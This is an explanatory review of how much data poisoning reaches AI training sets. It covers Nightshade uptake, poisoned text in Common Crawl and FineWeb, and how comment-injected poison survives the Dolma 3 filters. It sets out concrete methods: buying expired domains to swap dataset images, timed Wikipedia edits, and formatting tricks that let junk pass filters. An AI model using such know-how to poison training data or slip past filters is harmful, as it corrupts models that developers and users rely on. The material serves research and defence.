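Nightshade has been available to the public since January 2024. The number of its altered images that reach developers depends on how many are posted online and how many of those get through crawling and filtering. Researchers have started to measure this for text, but the public numbers for images are mostly download counts for tools like Nightshade.

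### Downloads and published images

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, according to the University of Chicago's *AI poisoning tool Nightshade received 250,000 downloads in 5 days* (2024). VentureBeat reported that the demand overwhelmed the university's servers and the lab had to add mirror links.

Later download totals combine Nightshade and Glaze. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) put the total at more than 8.8 million in June 2025. The highest figure, more than 13 million downloads across 170 countries, comes from LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao*, an undated speaker biography of Zhao, whose Chicago lab makes both tools.

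Most of these downloads are probably of Glaze, which was not made to poison base models. University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine* reports almost seven million Glaze downloads, apparently in early 2025. That would leave roughly two million for Nightshade by mid-2025.

Download counts are a poor guide to the number of poisoned images on the web. The same person may download every new version, while others try the program once or want to study it. Users may alter one picture or their whole portfolio, and some of the results never go online. Two million downloads could mean 20,000 poisoned images on the web if one download in a hundred led to a single published picture, or 20 million if every download led to ten.

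Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 Reddit posts from 25 communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to find the ones about concrete actions against AI. Nightshade (465 mentions) and Glaze (446) were the tools mentioned most often. In anti-AI communities, 58.8% of the posts about image protection, data poisoning or traps for web crawlers only discussed the tools, while 30.7% recommended using one and 7.5% explained how. These figures give a rough idea of how people talk about the tools, but they leave out artists who use Nightshade without posting about it.

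### Poisoned text in web archives

In 2026, efforts to spoil training data spread well beyond images. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, described a project that asks website owners to hide links to faulty training data in their pages. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, covered a program that serves generated nonsense to scrapers and is meant to make scraping unprofitable. Business Standard's *Can text-native web fonts protect websites from AI companies scraping data?* explains ShieldFont, a font that shows readers the original article while the page code contains different words. These projects mainly target language models.

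Zhang and colleagues checked whether any of this material had reached Common Crawl, the archive that also supplied the image links for LAION-5B. They found eight public addresses that Reddit users had identified as serving generated content, and downloaded every archived page from them. Three had output in the archive, and Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from them between January and June 2026. One page from a crawler trap called Nepenthes had also entered FineWeb, a public training set for language models.

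At around 3 billion pages per monthly snapshot, 564 documents are about one page in 32 million. The true number must be higher, because the team could only check addresses that someone had disclosed. But the tools' developers ran all three sites, and the one independent Poison Fountain installation on the list had no record in the archive. Only 14 of the documents came from Poison Fountain, which deliberately writes plausible errors. The rest came from traps built mainly to waste a crawler's time.

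Filters would probably not have removed much of the Poison Fountain material. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples from the service and had people check some of them. Of the code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the code passed a standard filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Adding a period to the end of each paragraph raised the pass rate of crawler-trap text from 16.4% to 91.9%. These filters check the form of a document, so the small amount of poison in the archive is probably due to how few sites serve it.

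The team left images out because testing them would need a separate training pipeline. Its results therefore can't show how common Nightshade images are.

### How altered files enter an image dataset

Most research on poisoning assumes that an attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker could gain that ability and gave the first practical demonstration.

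Carlini and colleagues' main method exploits datasets that, like LAION-5B, list web addresses instead of storing the images. Domain names expire, and whoever buys an expired name controls what later visitors download from it. In 2022, they looked up every domain name in ten such datasets and checked which ones were for sale. For $60, they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, an earlier LAION set, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each dataset, and the share was generally larger for older datasets.

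These shares are small compared with the 2% of a concept's images that Nightshade needed in training from scratch. The buyer can't change the captions, so if those on the expired sites resembled the captions in the rest of the dataset, $60 would replace about 0.01% of the dog images, or 1/200 of Nightshade's 2%. Carlini and colleagues note that a buyer could instead pick sites by their captions. For a rare subject, a single abandoned fan site might hold a large part of all the images.

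LAION filtered images by comparing them with their captions when it built its list, so a file swapped afterward also bypasses this filter unless the developer repeats the comparison.

Artists who own their websites could exploit the same weakness without buying anything. If an artist replaces an old picture with a Nightshade version at the same address, anyone who downloads the dataset later gets the poisoned file. Carlini and colleagues recommended that datasets publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes whenever the file does, and six of the ten now do. A strict hash check also rejects images with harmless changes such as resizing.

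Their second method works on datasets built by copying a site at predictable times. Someone who edits a Wikipedia article just before it is copied can get the edit into the dataset, even if a moderator undoes it a few minutes later.

### From web page to training set

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026) follows injected text through every stage of this process. It considers an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites and doesn't know which pages a crawler will visit. The team searched 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl snapshot for comment sections. They replaced real comments in the archived copies with poisoned questions and answers, about 37 words on average, and ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, an open training set for language models.

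The last column, calculated from the study's rates, starts from 100,000 pages.

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Rule-based filters (length, repetition, blocked sites) | 28.8% | 704 |
| English-language filters | 40.4% | 284 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 134 |

The overall rate is about 0.13%, although the study's introduction gives 0.15%. If 0.13% of documents were poisoned, they would outnumber the Wikipedia articles in Dolma 3, which make up 0.067%. It took 250 poisoned documents to plant a trigger in Souly and colleagues' language models. To get that many into the final set, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which could be done with automated commenting.

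Most of the losses came from filters applied to the whole page. The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of pages with poison, a difference the team did not consider significant. Poison could not get in through advertisements, because crawlers like Common Crawl's save the page before the advertisement loads.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but left in about two thirds of the false claims.

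The survival rate may be lower in real attacks than in this study. The team never posted anything on live sites, and many sites have spam protection that the page code doesn't show. Companies may also crawl and filter differently from Common Crawl and Dolma 3.

No published study appears to have followed poisoned images in the same way, and the text rates don't carry over because image pipelines filter on different things. Two figures given earlier allow a rough guess. LAION's last filter kept about 10% of images, and Microsoft's Mage team kept 13% of its raw pairs. If both rates applied to Nightshade images, about 1.3% would survive, so getting 1,000 into a training set would take about 77,000 on pages that crawlers visit. The real survival rate could be higher, since a Nightshade picture of a dog matches its caption better than most web images do, and Mage's raw pairs came from datasets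 that others had already filtered.

### Poisoned and generated images in scraped data

Nobody seems to have published a count of poisoned images in a public dataset. Researchers could produce one with the LightShed detector if they used old images to correct for its false alarms. LAION-5B dates from 2022, so copies downloaded that year can't contain Nightshade images, and every detection in them is a false alarm. If a detector flagged 10,000 of 10 million images from 2022 and 11,000 of 10 million similar images from a new scrape, about 1,000 of the new images, or 0.01%, would probably be poisoned. The comparison would need to account for changes in the mix of images on the web since 2022.

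*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrects for detector errors and estimates that about one in four crawlable pages had text written or edited by AI in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. For the period before commercial language models, the uncorrected share was much higher than the corrected one.

There is no comparable estimate for images in scraped data. Sorting a sample by eye would be unreliable, because people do only slightly better than guessing in the earlier studies that *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) cites. Single sites can hold large numbers of generated images. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) examined over 40 million images that users posted to Civitai in 2023 and 2024. That is about 0.7% of the size of LAION-5B, but it is unclear how many of the Civitai images any scraper collected.

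Whether poison can grow through the feedback loop of published images depends partly on what share of scraped images are generated. If that share were a quarter, poison would grow without new supply only if models amplified it more than fourfold. The largest amplification in Pan and colleagues' experiments was 2.2-fold, for a single prompt. At that level, the generated share would have to exceed 45% for poison to grow.

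### What image developers publish about their data

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe filters for quality and safety in some detail. *MONET* (2026), an open text-to-image dataset, still draws on LAION, but its makers kept only the LAION images that also appear in a later, safety-checked release. They then removed every image that any of several classifiers flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe. These steps cut the pool by 2.1%, to 118.6 million images.

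*HiDream-O1-Image* (2026) describes the data for a new generator. After removing duplicates, the developers filtered out images that were unsafe, unattractive or obviously watermarked. They also temporarily converted each image to JPEG and discarded those with unusually few bytes per pixel, a sign of heavy compression or little detail.

None of these filters targets small pixel changes. The JPEG test might slightly favor poisoned images, because added fine detail tends to make a file larger. A dataset that relies on LAION's old list can contain Nightshade images only where someone changed a file after 2022, and hash checks would catch those changes.

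HiDream-O1-Image might be immune to Nightshade because it works directly on pixels and has no feature extractor to mislead. But in the Nightshade study, the attack succeeded against DeepFloyd, which also works on pixels.

Model-written captions have become common, and both Mage and GPIC use them, but they barely weakened Nightshade in the laboratory. In Shan and colleagues' tests, a check for unusual training gradients (the weight changes that each image causes) caught under 32% of the poison. These results don't show how often commercial developers look for poison or what they find.

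The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, according to Business Standard. The summary could show which sources a developer used, but it doesn't have to include the number of poisoned images.

### Deployed image generators

None of the studies described so far documents a public image generator that got worse because of poisoned images from the web. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset. They also checked for anyone exploiting expired domains in the way they proposed and found nobody. Zhang and colleagues traced text into an archive and a training set, but not into a finished model.

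The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that poison does no harm. Developers rarely describe failed training runs. They test models before release, and if one draws cats for "dog", they can discard it or return to an earlier version without telling anyone. Outsiders can't detect poisoning from a company's spending either, since the company doesn't have to explain why it spends more on filtering or retraining.

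Damage that got through these tests would be hard to trace. If a generator draws a rare bird badly, the cause could be too few photos, poor captions or poison, and only someone with the training data could find out which. A small number of poisoned images would also do the most harm on rare subjects, where the fewest users would notice.

Millions of people use the popular generators, and they would quickly notice if one swapped common objects or produced noise for ordinary prompts. The lack of a known case is therefore stronger evidence against that kind of damage in released models than against subtle damage to rare concepts.

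Some Reddit users say they have tested the tools. In pro-AI and mixed communities, Zhang and colleagues found 31 posts that mentioned removing image protection, bypassing it or training on protected images. Fourteen of them reported a removal tool, removal code or a training test in which the protection failed. One post in a pro-AI community claimed that new image models learn from protected images without trouble. These reports come from people who mostly want the tools to fail, and many posts about image protection concern Glaze, so they are weak evidence of whether Nightshade affects a model trained on a whole scrape.
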